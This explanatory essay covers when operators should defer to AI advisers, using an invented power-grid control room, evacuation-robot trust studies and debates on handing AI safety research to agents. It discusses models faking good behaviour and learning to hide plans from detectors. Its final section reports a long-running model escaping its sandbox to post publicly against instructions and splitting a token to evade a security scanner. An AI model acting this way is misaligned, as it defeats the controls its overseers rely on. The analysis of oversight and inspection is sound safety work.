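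If the question does matter, the operator has some protection, because her screen asks "Accept or reject?", which reminds her that she can refuse. The screen might protect her more if it also stated what would happen after a rejection, since the prompt doesn't show her an alternative.

### Other evacuations

An earlier simulation suggests that people rely less on a guide once they know their surroundings. Robinette and Howard had 15 volunteers escape from a virtual shopping mall seven times, with a robot guiding them on six of the runs. All 15 followed it at least twice, but only five followed it every time. Six said they had followed it until they understood the layout, then took whatever way seemed fastest. Four lost trust in the robot when it led them past a marked exit to one further away. The volunteers were all male students, and some were probably bored by the last few runs.

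The grid operator knows her network far better than those students knew the mall, so she may be more willing to overrule the adviser than people in an unfamiliar building are to overrule a robot. That advantage shrinks if she is out of practice, or if the emergency has changed the grid so much that her knowledge no longer applies.

Wagner's group has since repeated the surprise alarm with more people. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning 112 participants, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95 per cent followed it. The study provides stronger evidence than the first experiment that people will follow a robot away from the exit they know. It is less informative about the effect of a robot's bad record, because it mainly compared individuals with groups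 and two approaches to robot design.

People do not always follow robots, however. Wagner's review describes an experiment by Boukas and colleagues (2015) in which only about 12 per cent of evacuees followed the robot. The gap between 12 and 95 per cent is too wide to put down to chance. The robots, the buildings and the presence of other people all differed, so neither figure should be quoted as the rate at which people follow machines in a crisis.

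People sometimes comply with a robot they suspect is dangerous, even when there is no emergency. Wagner and colleagues report an experiment by Booth and others in which a robot asked students to let it into a locked dormitory. Fifteen people thought it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them let it in anyway. No fire alarm was sounding and they presumably had enough time to refuse, so stress can't fully explain why people comply.

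### Apologies and explanations

What a robot tells people can change whether they follow it, even when its guidance stays the same. In another set of virtual evacuations, Wagner's group had a robot apologise for getting lost, or promise to be a better guide next time. According to Wagner's slides, the trust rate was about 23 per cent when the robot gave the message early, and about 70 per cent when it gave the message during the emergency, just before people chose an exit.

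*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) used a simulation in which a robot pointed one way while a crowd of animated people went another. Participants were more likely to follow the robot if it gave an explanation.

A designer could use these findings to get people out of a burning building faster. But a machine can easily be made to apologize, and an apology raises trust in a robot whether or not someone has corrected its map. If the grid adviser adds a sentence of reassurance at the moment of decision, the operator may accept more of its plans whether or not they are sound. An explanation is more useful when she can check part of it, for example by looking at the power line that the adviser reports as overloaded.

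### Trust without a shared history

Most people in these experiments trusted the robot before they had any experience with it. In the bonus maze, 85 per cent chose to use it the first time, and in the simulated emergency 70 per cent did. Some who declined in the emergency said they did not want to put their lives in the hands of a machine.

Organisation researchers call this kind of trust "swift trust". They developed the idea to explain how temporary teams, such as film crews or disaster-response teams, work together without first getting to know one another. A paramedic who arrives at an accident relies on a firefighter she has never met because she knows what firefighters do, how they train and who sends them. She has no time to find out whether this particular firefighter is good at the job, so she trusts the role and the institution behind it.

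Trust earned through use comes from seeing what a particular person or machine does. It takes longer to form than swift trust, but it can be more specific. An operator who has worked with the adviser for two years may know that it handles storms well and equipment failures badly. Someone with only swift trust can't make that distinction, and their trust also depends on things that may have little to do with the machine's ability, such as a uniform or the words "Emergency Guide Robot" painted on its side.

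Swift trust is often reasonable. Fire services test their recruits, so a firefighter's uniform is good evidence of competence. The robot's label would also be good evidence if a fire department had tested every robot that carried it, but in the experiment no such testing backed the label.

An engineer sent from a neighbouring power company to help during the emergency would have either swift trust in the adviser or none. The regular operator's trust appears to be earned, but part of it is swift as well. She has never seen the adviser handle an emergency of this kind, and the version on duty is at most a month old. To that extent she is trusting its name and the company that installed it, much as the paramedic trusts the firefighter's uniform. Unlike the paramedic, she may believe she is relying on experience, and so feel less need to check.

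The staged fire shows how the two kinds of trust can compete. People who had watched the robot circle had only a little direct experience of it, all bad, but when the alarm sounded, its lights, label and pointing arms seem to have mattered more. An operator might similarly fail to use what she knows about the adviser's weaknesses just when she needs it, unless something on the screen reminds her.

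### The Patriot crews and Stanislav Petrov

Soldiers have had to make similar decisions with real weapons. On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both men on board. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar and would have been heading for the battery itself. The crew also knew that the aircraft had not answered the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. They had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

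Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre on the night of 26 September 1983. The computer reported that satellites had detected the launch of an American missile, and then four more. Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he had only minutes, because they would need time to decide on a response before any missiles landed. He told them it was a false alarm. He knew that the system was new, that ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and that an American surprise attack would probably involve far more than five missiles. He later said he was far from certain. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

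Petrov had several minutes to decide, while the Patriot crew facing the Tornado had one, and he could compare the warning with what he knew about nuclear strategy. The crew's main independent check was the missing reply, which they would expect from a missile but also from a friendly aircraft with a faulty transmitter. If they waited and the system was right, they might die within seconds, whereas Petrov could report his doubts without ending his country's ability to respond.

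A decision has to be judged by how it would work out across all the cases that look the same to the person making it. The outcomes alone therefore don't show that Petrov was right to doubt his machine or that the crews were wrong to believe theirs. An officer who dismissed every warning without thinking would also have been right that night, but would have been disastrously wrong in a real attack.

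Some invented figures show how to do this for an air-defence crew. Suppose that firing at a friendly aircraft kills two people, while holding fire against a real missile kills five on average. The crew should then fire if the target has a more than 29 per cent chance of being a missile. Suppose also that the system recognises every missile but mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. During 5,000 friendly flights, it would raise five false alarms.

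| Real missiles during 5,000 friendly flights | Chance that a target classified as a missile is one | Policy that costs fewer lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | Hold fire |
| 2 | 29% | Neither (both cost 10 lives) |
| 10 | 67% | Fire |

The system's accuracy and the symbol on the crew's screen are the same in every row. Only the numbers of missiles and friendly aircraft in the sky differ. A crew with a minute to decide can hardly work these out, but their commanders could have estimated them beforehand. Even a crew that follows the better policy will sometimes make mistakes, killing people on its own side if the policy is to fire, or letting a missile through if it is to hold fire.

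The grid operator's position is closer to the Patriot crew's if the adviser's screen is her only source of information, and closer to Petrov's if she can phone a power station and ask for its readings. The call helps only if those readings come from the station's own instruments. If the station's staff are looking at the same faulty data as the adviser, their agreement will make her more confident in the plan without making it safer.

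## When it is reasonable to defer to a system that can be inspected only in part

Suppose the operator on the invented grid has worked out a plan, and the adviser recommends a different one. If the adviser is right more often than she is, it seems foolish to prefer her own plan. Philosophers have discussed the same problem with human experts, asking whether a layperson should weigh an expert's verdict against her own reasons, or adopt it and set those reasons aside. With an AI system, the operator also has to allow for faults that engineers may have missed, because they can inspect it only in part.

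### The track-record argument

The philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski argued for adopting an authority's verdict. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls their reasoning the track-record argument. If an authority reliably outperforms someone, she will be right most often by replacing her own reasons with its verdict. Doing anything less, such as balancing her own evidence against the verdict, risks making her less accurate.

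Suppose the only choice is whether to cut power. The adviser is right in 90 cases out of 100, the operator is right in 70, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in about 34 cases, with the adviser right in 27 of them and the operator in seven. If she always follows the adviser, she will be right 90 times. If she follows her own judgment in a quarter of the disagreements, but can't tell in which ones she is right, she will be right only 85 times.

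Weighing both opinions leads to the same choice. If cutting and not cutting seemed equally likely to be right beforehand, the adviser's verdict gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of its answer, and the operator's contrary opinion gives odds of 7 to 3 against it. Combined, the odds are nearly 4 to 1 in favour of the adviser's answer. The operator's reasons should change the decision only if they outweigh odds of 9 to 1.

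The argument for always deferring to a better judge works only for someone who can't tell when that judge is likely to be wrong. Suppose an AI adviser is right in 90 of 100 cases, more often than the person it advises. In ten of those 100 cases, she has learned by phone about damage that the adviser's sensors don't show. In those ten, the adviser is right five times and she is right nine times. If she overrides it in those cases and follows it in the rest, she will be right 94 times, compared with 90 if she always defers.

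### Why the argument may be weaker for AI

Lange uses the term "artificial epistemic authority" for an AI system that is in a much better position than its user to answer questions in some field. He thinks some probably exist. He also grants that the track-record argument is especially appealing for these systems, since some narrow systems are free of human biases, fatigue, and social or economic pressure. But he argues that three familiar objections to the argument are also stronger for AI.

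No authority considers everything. A patient knows that her doctor may have overlooked something, but the users of a system with excellent statistics may assume that it has already taken their own reasons into account. For example, a grid operator might know that a repair crew is working on a line. After 10,000 harmless recommendations, she could easily assume that the system's advice accounts for the crew.

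Another objection is that people can become stuck with a bad authority. Lange argues that AI systems lack the warning signs that human experts give when they hesitate, contradict themselves or ignore the standards of their profession. This argument applies better to a system that only labels images than to a language model, which can express doubt and write out its reasoning. But a language model can also claim false confidence, as the one that Arghal and colleagues tested often did, so a lack of hesitation is weak evidence that a plan is sound.

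Finally, a person who sets her own reasons aside to defer to a system may not learn the reasons for its answer. Lange gives the example of a doctor who adopts a diagnosis without knowing which features the system weighed most heavily. Similarly, if another power station failed ten minutes after a decision, a grid operator who had accepted the plan without knowing the reasons for it couldn't tell whether it still made sense.

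Lange proposes what he calls a total evidence view, on which the system's output counts as one strong reason among the user's others. In practice, the user defers by default but withholds or reconsiders her deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the system's validated domain;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees;
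- the user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

This is closer to Raz and Zagzebski's position than it sounds. They could accept the domain and error conditions, because a system that is outside its field or keeps making mistakes isn't an authority on the question. The disagreement is about whether users should still weigh their own reasons. On a strict reading of the track-record argument, the operator should ignore her phone call, whereas on Lange's view she should use it. The figures above favour Lange, provided that the adviser doesn't already have the information from the call. If it did, the operator would be counting that information twice.

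### The four conditions in an emergency

The condition that the adviser be within its validated domain causes the most trouble in a crisis. A crisis differs from routine operation by definition, so a cautious operator could always conclude that the condition isn't met, and so never defer when deferring matters most.

How new an emergency looks depends on how much detail the engineers use to describe it. If they describe it only as "overloaded lines", it may resemble all five emergencies in the record. Suppose they instead compare ten measurements with the ranges covered by their tests, and each measurement independently has a 90 per cent chance of falling within its range. All ten will fall within their ranges in only 35 per cent of emergencies. With 30 measurements, the figure is 4 per cent. There is no neutral level of detail, so the engineers have to decide in advance which differences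 would affect the adviser's method.

Lange's account is about belief, and a person who doubts a verdict can often leave the question open. A control-room operator can't, because rejecting the system's plan either leaves the grid as it is or commits her to a plan of her own. She has never handled this kind of emergency either, so the unfamiliar conditions should lower her confidence in both plans. She has to judge which plan they undermine more.

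Weighing reasons takes time as well. With four minutes, she can use the conditions only if other people have done most of the work beforehand:

| Reason to withhold deference | What engineers can do beforehand | What is left for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the validated domain | Record the tested range of each important measurement | Read a warning on her screen |
| Bias or recurring errors | Review the logs and repeat the tests after every update | Notice new errors during the emergency |
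| A reliable second source disagrees | Arrange a source with its own data | Make one call |
| She knows something relevant that the adviser doesn't | List what information the adviser receives | Compare the list with what she knows |

The last row is the hardest to prepare and the one where a person contributes most. A short list of the adviser's inputs would help that person more than a general instruction to think critically.

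Lange expects his account to reduce the loss of human skill, because experts must stay alert for reasons not to defer. That seems optimistic for the grid. If such reasons arise a few times in 10,000 recommendations, the operator gets very little practice at recognising them, even though the account depends on her ability to do so.

Lange concludes that few current systems easily qualify as authorities. To qualify, they would need sustained accuracy in their domain, continuing reliability checks and a way for users to detect when one of the four conditions applies. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems can come close if they have been through rigorous clinical validation. The invented adviser wouldn't qualify as an authority in emergencies, since it has handled only five. But this doesn't mean the operator should reject the plan, because an adviser that isn't an authority may still do better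 than she would alone.

### What inspection can reveal and miss

A hidden defect is a flaw that appears only under conditions that the track record doesn't cover. Engineers can look for one by testing the adviser's behaviour, reading its written reasoning or analysing its internal workings.

In a behavioural test, engineers simulate an emergency and see what the adviser recommends. They could also train a version without the records of one past emergency, then test it on that emergency to see how it handles one it has never seen. Behavioural tests examine the recommendation itself, which matters most, and engineers can repeat them after every update. But the tests cover only situations that someone thought of, and their results are misleading if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test.

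Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can reveal problems that a test result doesn't show. For instance, an adviser might recommend the right cut because it misread a sensor and then made a second mistake that cancelled out the first. When the agents that Shi and colleagues tested were about to break their word, their written plans often revealed that intention.

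An AI adviser's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision, because it can do part of its calculation without writing it down. If engineers penalise the adviser during training whenever its reasoning looks dangerous, it may learn to leave out the dangerous-looking sentences while recommending the same plans. The operator also has no time to read several pages during an emergency, although a separate program could search them for warning signs.

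Internal analysis examines the numbers a model computes as it processes its input, rather than the text it writes. Engineers can record these numbers, called activations. To build a simple detector, they could give the adviser sensor readings they know to be accurate in some cases and faulty in others, then look for a formula that separates the two sets of activations. If the formula also works on new cases, it may show whether the adviser is treating a reading as faulty, regardless of its written reasoning.

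Engineers can build such a detector only for problems they have examples of. A detector that works on ordinary days may stop working in an emergency, when the activations are also unusual. Retraining can change what the activations mean, so the engineers would have to check the detector every month. Even if the detector works perfectly, it shows only that the adviser has recognised a faulty sensor, not that the adviser's plan is safe.

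Combining inspection methods helps if they miss different defects. Two inspections that each catch 40 per cent of defects will together catch 64 per cent if they are independent, but only 40 per cent if they miss the same defects. They are likely to miss the same defects when the same engineers design both inspections around the emergencies they can imagine.

The company could test how far a clean result can be trusted by planting defects in some copies of the adviser, mixing them with sound copies, and asking inspectors to find the defective ones without knowing which they are. If the inspectors found 18 out of 20 planted defects, the estimated catch rate would be 90 per cent, though the true rate could be as low as 72 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The sound copies would show how often the inspectors raise false alarms. However, planted defects may be easier to find than natural ones,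 because people can only plant the kinds of defect they have already thought of.

### Working out the grid decision

With a catch rate and a rate of false alarms, it is possible to calculate whether the operator should defer. The calculation also needs an expected failure rate for the adviser in emergencies. Suppose the engineers begin with a uniform prior, which means that they consider every failure rate between 0 and 100 per cent equally likely. After n emergencies without harm, the expected failure rate is then

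1 ÷ (n + 2).

The estimated chance that the adviser's plan will fail is 1/2 before the first emergency, 1/3 after one emergency without a failure, and 1/7, or about 14.3 per cent, after five. Suppose also that operators working alone fail in 20 per cent of emergencies, and that a failure does the same harm whoever chose the plan. After five emergencies without a failure, the operator should then accept the adviser's plan, because it is less likely to fail than the operator's own.

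The 1/7 applies only if this emergency tests the same abilities as the earlier five. Now add a chance, h, that the adviser has a hidden defect that is certain to make it fail in this new kind of emergency. The chance that its plan fails becomes

h + (1 − h) ÷ 7.

This reaches 20 per cent when h is 1/15, or about 6.7 per cent. Above that level, the operator does better alone.

Suppose the engineers put h at 10 per cent before they inspect the adviser. That is roughly the probability of a defect after two monthly updates if each had a 5 per cent chance of introducing such a defect. They can choose between an inspection that catches 90 per cent of defects and one that catches 40 per cent. Both wrongly flag 5 per cent of sound advisers. With the better inspection, 1 per cent of all advisers are defective and pass, while 85.5 per cent are sound and pass. An adviser that passes therefore has a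 1 ÷ 86.5, or about 1.2 per cent, chance of being defective.

| Result | Chance of a hidden defect | Chance that the adviser's plan fails | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 10% | 22.9% | Operator alone |
| Clean result from the 40% inspection | 6.6% | 19.9% | Adviser, by a hair |
| Clean result from the 90% inspection | 1.2% | 15.3% | Adviser |
| Alarm from the 90% inspection | 67% | 71% | Operator alone |

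Without an inspection, the operator should reject the plan, because the suspected defect outweighs the adviser's record. A clean result from either inspection reverses that decision, though the weaker inspection barely does so. The operator should still reject the plan if the weaker inspection caught fewer than 39 per cent of defects, or if the engineers' initial doubt were 11 per cent. A clean result from the better inspection would justify deference even if their initial doubt were as high as 40 per cent.

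The two inspections differ even more in their value before the result is known. If the operator follows the adviser after a clean result and works alone after an alarm, the overall chance of failure is 15.9 per cent with the better inspection and 19.9 per cent with the weaker one. The chance of failure is 20 per cent if the operator works alone without any inspection, so the company gains almost nothing from the weaker inspection, even though a clean result from it technically favours the adviser.

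The 6.7 per cent threshold also depends heavily on how good the operators are. It rises to 12.5 per cent if they fail 25 per cent of the time, and falls to 0.8 per cent if they fail 15 per cent of the time. So if operators lose skill by relying on the adviser, relying on it becomes more reasonable, even though the adviser is no better and the grid is less safe. The threshold depends just as much on the assumption of equal costs. If failures from the adviser's plans were 40 per cent more costly than the operators' own, deferring wouldn't be reasonable even with no chance of a hidden defect.

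### Why 1/7 and 45 per cent are both right

An earlier calculation found that five clean emergencies are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent. An operator whose own failure rate is 20 per cent would reject the plan if she compared her rate with that upper limit, although the expected rate of 14.3 per cent favours accepting it.

The 45 per cent is an upper bound, so it is the figure to use when someone asks how high the failure rate could plausibly be. The 14.3 per cent is an average over all possible failure rates, giving more weight to those that make five clean emergencies more likely. Someone choosing between two plans who wants the fewest failures in the long run should use the average. On the uniform prior, there is only about a 3 per cent chance that the true rate is above 45 per cent.

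The adviser's 45 per cent is an upper bound and the operators' 20 per cent is an average, so the two are not directly comparable. If the 20 per cent came from one failure in five emergencies, the operators' upper bound would be 66 per cent, and their expected rate, with the same uniform prior, would be 2/7, or about 29 per cent. The adviser would look better on either measure. The operators' 20 per cent can be treated as a fixed figure only if it comes from a much longer record.

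Unlike the bound, the average depends on the choice of prior, which is a weakness. A uniform prior starts from an expected failure rate of 50 per cent, which seems harsh for an adviser that engineers have tested. Another common prior gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100 per cent, and produces an expected rate of 1/12 after five clean emergencies. With that prior, deference would be worthwhile until the chance of a hidden defect reached about 13 per cent. The engineers who earlier calculated a 5 per cent risk made an even more favourable assumption, starting with 50 per cent confidence that the adviser had no fault at all.

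### The cost of refusing good advice

The operator can do just as much harm by refusing a good plan as by accepting a bad one. If she refuses a necessary power cut and the failure spreads as a result, the whole city, rather than one district, may lose lifts, heating and medical equipment. Hospitals would have to run on generators, and water pumps could stop. Restoring a collapsed grid also takes longer than reconnecting a district, partly because many power stations need outside electricity to start.

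Suppose the adviser's failures are independent of the operators' failures. By the table's numbers, in 1,000 emergencies where the adviser has passed the better inspection, an operator who always refuses its plan causes about 169 avoidable failures, in which her own plan fails and the adviser's would have worked. An operator who always accepts causes about 122, in which the adviser's plan fails and her own would have worked. Without the inspection, accepting causes more avoidable failures than refusing, about 183 compared with 154.

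These failures are not equally visible. If a cut proves needless and someone dies, investigators can find the adviser's recommendation in the log and ask why the operator accepted it. If she refuses and the grid collapses, the emergency may seem to be the cause, because nobody tried the rejected plan. An operator who fears blame will therefore tend to refuse too often. In a company that tells its staff to follow the adviser, the same fear could make her accept too often.

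Inspectors face a similar choice when they decide how suspicious to be. Operators working alone fail 20 per cent of the time. Missing a defect makes failure certain, which adds 80 percentage points. A false alarm makes the operator work alone when a sound adviser would have failed only 14.3 per cent of the time, which adds 5.7 points. One missed defect therefore does as much harm as 14 false alarms, so inspectors should raise an alarm even on fairly weak evidence. If operators alone failed 60 per cent of the time, a false alarm would do slightly more harm than a missed defect. Strict inspection makes sense where people have a good alternative to the adviser, but it can do harm where they don't.

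### Clymer's conditions for handing work to AI

Some AI researchers face a similar decision on a much larger scale. Clymer (2025) asks when an AI company should let AI agents take over the research that keeps future systems safe. He counts the work as handed over once agents do most of the company's AI research and human oversight makes little difference to safety. This could happen without anyone deciding it. He points out that if agents completed 10,000 four-hour tasks a day, a person's approval of the results would be a formality, even if it were still required.

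Like the grid calculation, his test is comparative. He doesn't ask whether the agents are safe in any absolute sense, only whether handing over is safer than continuing with human oversight. People can leak secrets, sabotage training data or make mistakes, so keeping them in charge isn't automatically the safer choice. Handing over improves safety, he argues, if two conditions hold:

- **Capability:** the agents are better than the people they replace at everything relevant to the task.
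- **Trust:** the agents are about as safe as they appear in tests, and will remain safer than the people they replace until the task is finished.

Clymer expects the capability condition to be fairly easy to check. A company could talk to the agents at length, watch them work alongside its staff, and test them on long-term research. For that test, it would remove a year or two of recent research from their training data and see whether they could reproduce the results.

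The trust condition is harder to meet. Clymer mainly argues that if agents behave safely in tests that resemble the real task, they will probably behave safely in the task too, unless they are faking good behaviour. But a test can't resemble a task that amounts to years of work, so he argues that the agents would have to keep testing one another as the work became harder, and correct small faults before they grew. He compares this to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a small push. He also argues that monitoring agents and restricting what they can do might keep the work safe even if they were untrustworthy.

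A simple model shows why repair matters to Clymer's comparison with a bowl. Suppose each generation of agents builds the next, with a 5 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault each time. If nobody repairs the faults, there is a 40 per cent chance of at least one after ten generations. If a faulty generation repairs its fault in 80 per cent of cases when it builds its successor, the chance that any given generation is faulty levels off at about 6 per cent. But some faults may damage the ability or inclination to make repairs. If all of them prevent repair, the chance of a fault after ten generations is again 40 per cent. Clymer's argument therefore depends on what kind of faults arise as well as how many, and he says he doesn't know whether the comparison holds in practice.

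### Objections to Clymer's plan

In *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, Yudkowsky asks how people who can't tell good arguments about AI safety from bad ones could train an AI to give them good ones. He imagines that in 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy wanted an AI to say honestly whether the foundation's forecasts of advanced AI rested on groundless thinking. If the foundation's judges always rewarded reassuring essays, an AI trained on their ratings would learn to reassure them. He argues that ordinary machine learning works when people can check whether a problem has been solved, but that here the AI would find and exploit the flaws in their checking.

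Clymer agrees that training on approval alone would fail. He suggests that agents should learn how people improve their opinions over time. An AI that imitates a good researcher working for three months could create one that imitates the same researcher working for six months, which could create one for twelve, and so on up to decades. Each step would be small, so the main danger would be a successor that fakes good behaviour. Yudkowsky compares this to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, and so on up to 140. Clymer accepts the comparison if "creating" replaces "controlling". He says the people at the start could not control the agents at the end, but each generation could justifiably trust the next.

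Yudkowsky also doubts that anyone could train an AI to imitate him without it becoming dangerous. Clymer replies that he wouldn't be surprised if such an AI became dangerous by default, and he regards preventing this as the main problem for human researchers.

Oliver Habryka presses Clymer on the risk of training an agent against a detector. If the detector finds the agent planning to behave well now and betray its developers later, and the developers train the agent until the detector stops finding such plans, they may only have taught it to hide them. Clymer suggests using one detector to check whether training against another has worked. Habryka answers that developers mostly wouldn't know whether they had removed the problem or only the signal. Clymer agrees that they would have to be constantly suspicious of their own progress.

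In the grid example, if the company discards every adviser that fails the better inspection, an adviser that passes has a 1.2 per cent chance of a hidden defect. If the company instead trains each adviser until it passes, and the training hides defects without removing them, every adviser passes and the chance stays at 10 per cent. The inspection report would look the same in both cases, but the operator should accept the plan only in the first. Another participant in the discussion says developers should use a detector to reject models and then try a different training method. This is safer than training against the detector, although a company that tried enough methods could still end up with a defective model that the detector happened to miss.

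John Wentworth objects to the chain of imitations. Clymer had suggested that many researchers working for three months each could together do what one researcher does in six. Wentworth replies that some problems can't be divided this way, because each step depends on the one before, and that too much is lost when one researcher hands work to the next. He also argues that a combination of safe parts may not be safe, and says that the research organisation Ought tried roughly this experiment years ago and it did not work.

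Clymer concedes that the chain was an illustration and probably a poor design. He expects developers instead to train agents mostly on tasks with answers that a computer can check, and then a little on tasks that are harder to judge. Wentworth answers that this relies on good performance at checkable tasks carrying over to a task that nobody can check, which is judging whether the next generation is safe. Clymer replies that the checkable tasks would supply much of the agents' ability, and that he and Wentworth disagree mostly about the final training on harder-to-judge tasks. He still thinks people could trust the result if the agents were not faking, seemed very competent and safe, and were likely to stay that way.

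Another objection in the same discussion does not involve deception. A sincerely kind and well-behaved musician might do terrible damage if someone put him in charge of the economy. Clymer replies that developers would have to establish competence separately. That is a fair answer when they know which skills the new task requires. But the grid operator's emergency is of a new kind, so the company may not know which skills to test, and the adviser could fail because it lacks one of them, even if no inspection found any deception.

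Clymer's critics have a stronger case about research than they would about managing a power grid. Engineers can check a grid plan against the physics of power lines, and they usually learn within hours whether the lights stayed on. A wrong conclusion about the safety of a future AI system might go unnoticed until that system was in use. The longer mistakes take to discover, the less a record of apparent success supports deference, and the more the case for deference has to rest on inspection.

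## How authority can be granted, limited and withdrawn

During the sixth emergency, the operator in the invented control room can only accept or reject the adviser's plan. Months earlier, her company could have let the adviser make small power cuts on its own but not large ones, kept a well-tested older version for emergencies, or prepared a simpler plan for her to use after a rejection. These arrangements set the adviser's authority, meaning what it may do without someone's approval. Each needs a trigger, such as an event or a measurement, that changes that authority.

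### Authority that grows with a record

An AI system might be given more authority because it has a good record. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes rules for people and AI agents that hand tasks to one another. Under its system of "graduated authority", agents that have earned little trust face mandatory oversight and caps on the value of their transactions, while agents with a strong reputation work with little intervention. The paper also notes that an agent with an excellent overall reputation may still not meet someone's requirements for a high-stakes task.

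Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. The grid adviser didn't choose its tasks, but 9,995 of its 10,000 recommendations were routine, which inflates its record in much the same way. Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing a single reputation score with a set of signed credentials, each for a particular skill. They also suggest judging how an agent works, such as whether it followed safety procedures.

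The company could apply this by letting the adviser act alone on a type of task once it has 299 clean cases of that type, enough to put the failure rate below 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The monthly numbers here are invented:

| Type of task | Cases a month | Time to reach 299 |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing supply and demand | 350 | 26 days |
| Rerouting power around planned repairs | 45 | 7 months |
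| Responding to a single failed line | 5 | 5 years |
| Emergencies | 0.2 | 125 years |

If the company had kept a single count for all tasks, the adviser would have reached 299 in about three weeks and gained authority over everything, including emergencies. If each task has its own count and the counts restart at each monthly retraining, only balancing is frequent enough to ever qualify. That may be the right result, because a record can justify independence in frequent tasks, but authority in emergencies has to be based on tests and inspection. The company also cannot raise the stakes gradually to expose an adviser that misbehaves only when they are high, because an emergency raises them all at once.

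Giving an AI system more authority also tends to reduce the evidence that supports doing so. Tomašev and colleagues count cheaper monitoring among the benefits of trust, but if the company properly checks only one recommendation in ten, 10,000 recommendations yield 1,000 checked cases. The upper bound on the rate of faulty plans is then 0.3 per cent, compared with 0.03 per cent if every recommendation were checked. A company could avoid this by continuing to check a fixed share of plans, chosen at random, however good the record becomes.

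The proposed framework withdraws authority through automatic "circuit breakers", which cancel an agent's permissions if its reputation drops suddenly or a detector flags suspicious behaviour. In an emergency, almost everything the adviser does is unusual, so a detector that seems sensible on an ordinary day may cut it off just when the operator needs it. How often this would happen is unknown, because the framework is based on research into human organisations and computer security, not on a trial.

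### Limits by stakes and reversibility

A company can also set limits by type of action, whatever the system's record. Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permission for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. In areas such as healthcare and critical infrastructure, an agent would get permission only for the task at hand, and sometimes only after a person had approved it. The permission would expire when the task ended. For the grid, the rules might look like this:

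| Action | What the company can reverse | The adviser's authority |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust a power station's output | Nearly everything | Acts alone |
| Cut off up to 2,000 homes for ten minutes | Most of the effects | Acts alone in an emergency, up to 10,000 homes in total |
| Cut off a district | The cut, but not injuries or deaths | Needs the operator's approval |
| Cut off a hospital | The cut, but not injuries or deaths | Needs approval from the operator and a supervisor |

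These limits reduce the harm the adviser can do alone, even if its record is misleading. They also let the adviser make small cuts while the operator checks the large one, so she has an option between accepting and rejecting it.

Rules for inaction are harder to write. Tomašev and colleagues say that a failure in an irreversible, highly critical task must lead to immediate termination or a call to a person. Stopping is usually safe when an agent is about to send money or delete a database. But if an agent stops while a power grid is failing, the grid may collapse, which may be harder to reverse than cutting power to a district. The company therefore has to classify "do nothing" along with the other actions.

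Small permitted actions can also add up to a large one. If there were no cap of 10,000 homes, the adviser could cut off 2,000 homes fifty times without asking anyone. The cap prevents that, but an agent may combine other permitted steps in ways nobody thought to list.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company gave some of its staff access to the model, paused that access after several incidents, and later restored it.

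In one incident, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it instead followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for code. Its sandbox, a closed environment, was supposed to block outside access, and earlier models had stopped there. This model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted its entry. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen and used the method, so the company couldn't reverse what the model had done.

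In another incident, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, which works like a password. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them while its program was running, so the scanner never processed the whole token. It wrote, to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get round the scanner. A rule applied to one action at a time could easily miss this, because each step can look acceptable on its own.

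During the pause, OpenAI built new tests from the failures and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks. It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it. It also made long sessions easier for users to inspect and control.

OpenAI gives two kinds of evidence for restoring access. First, it replayed a "small set" of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low in severity. Second, it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it began restoring access.

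The replays show that the safeguards work better against failures OpenAI already knew about. But the company doesn't say how many situations it replayed or what share of the unwanted actions the monitor caught. Even if the monitor had caught 20 out of 20, it could still miss 14 per cent of such actions in general. The same incidents had prompted the redesign, so the replays were not an independent test. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. It did no harm because it timed out before it ran, so the low rating seems partly due to luck.

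The weeks without a serious incident are useful evidence because they came from real work, though OpenAI doesn't say how much. But if the model had found a way round the monitor, OpenAI might not have noticed. The grid company's logs have the same weakness.

This evidence seems sufficient for the limited internal access that OpenAI restored, with a monitor and the ability to pause it again. It would be much weaker grounds for releasing the model widely or letting it take irreversible actions. Similarly, if a grid company had suspended its AI adviser, a few good replays might justify letting the adviser make recommendations again, but not letting it cut power on its own.

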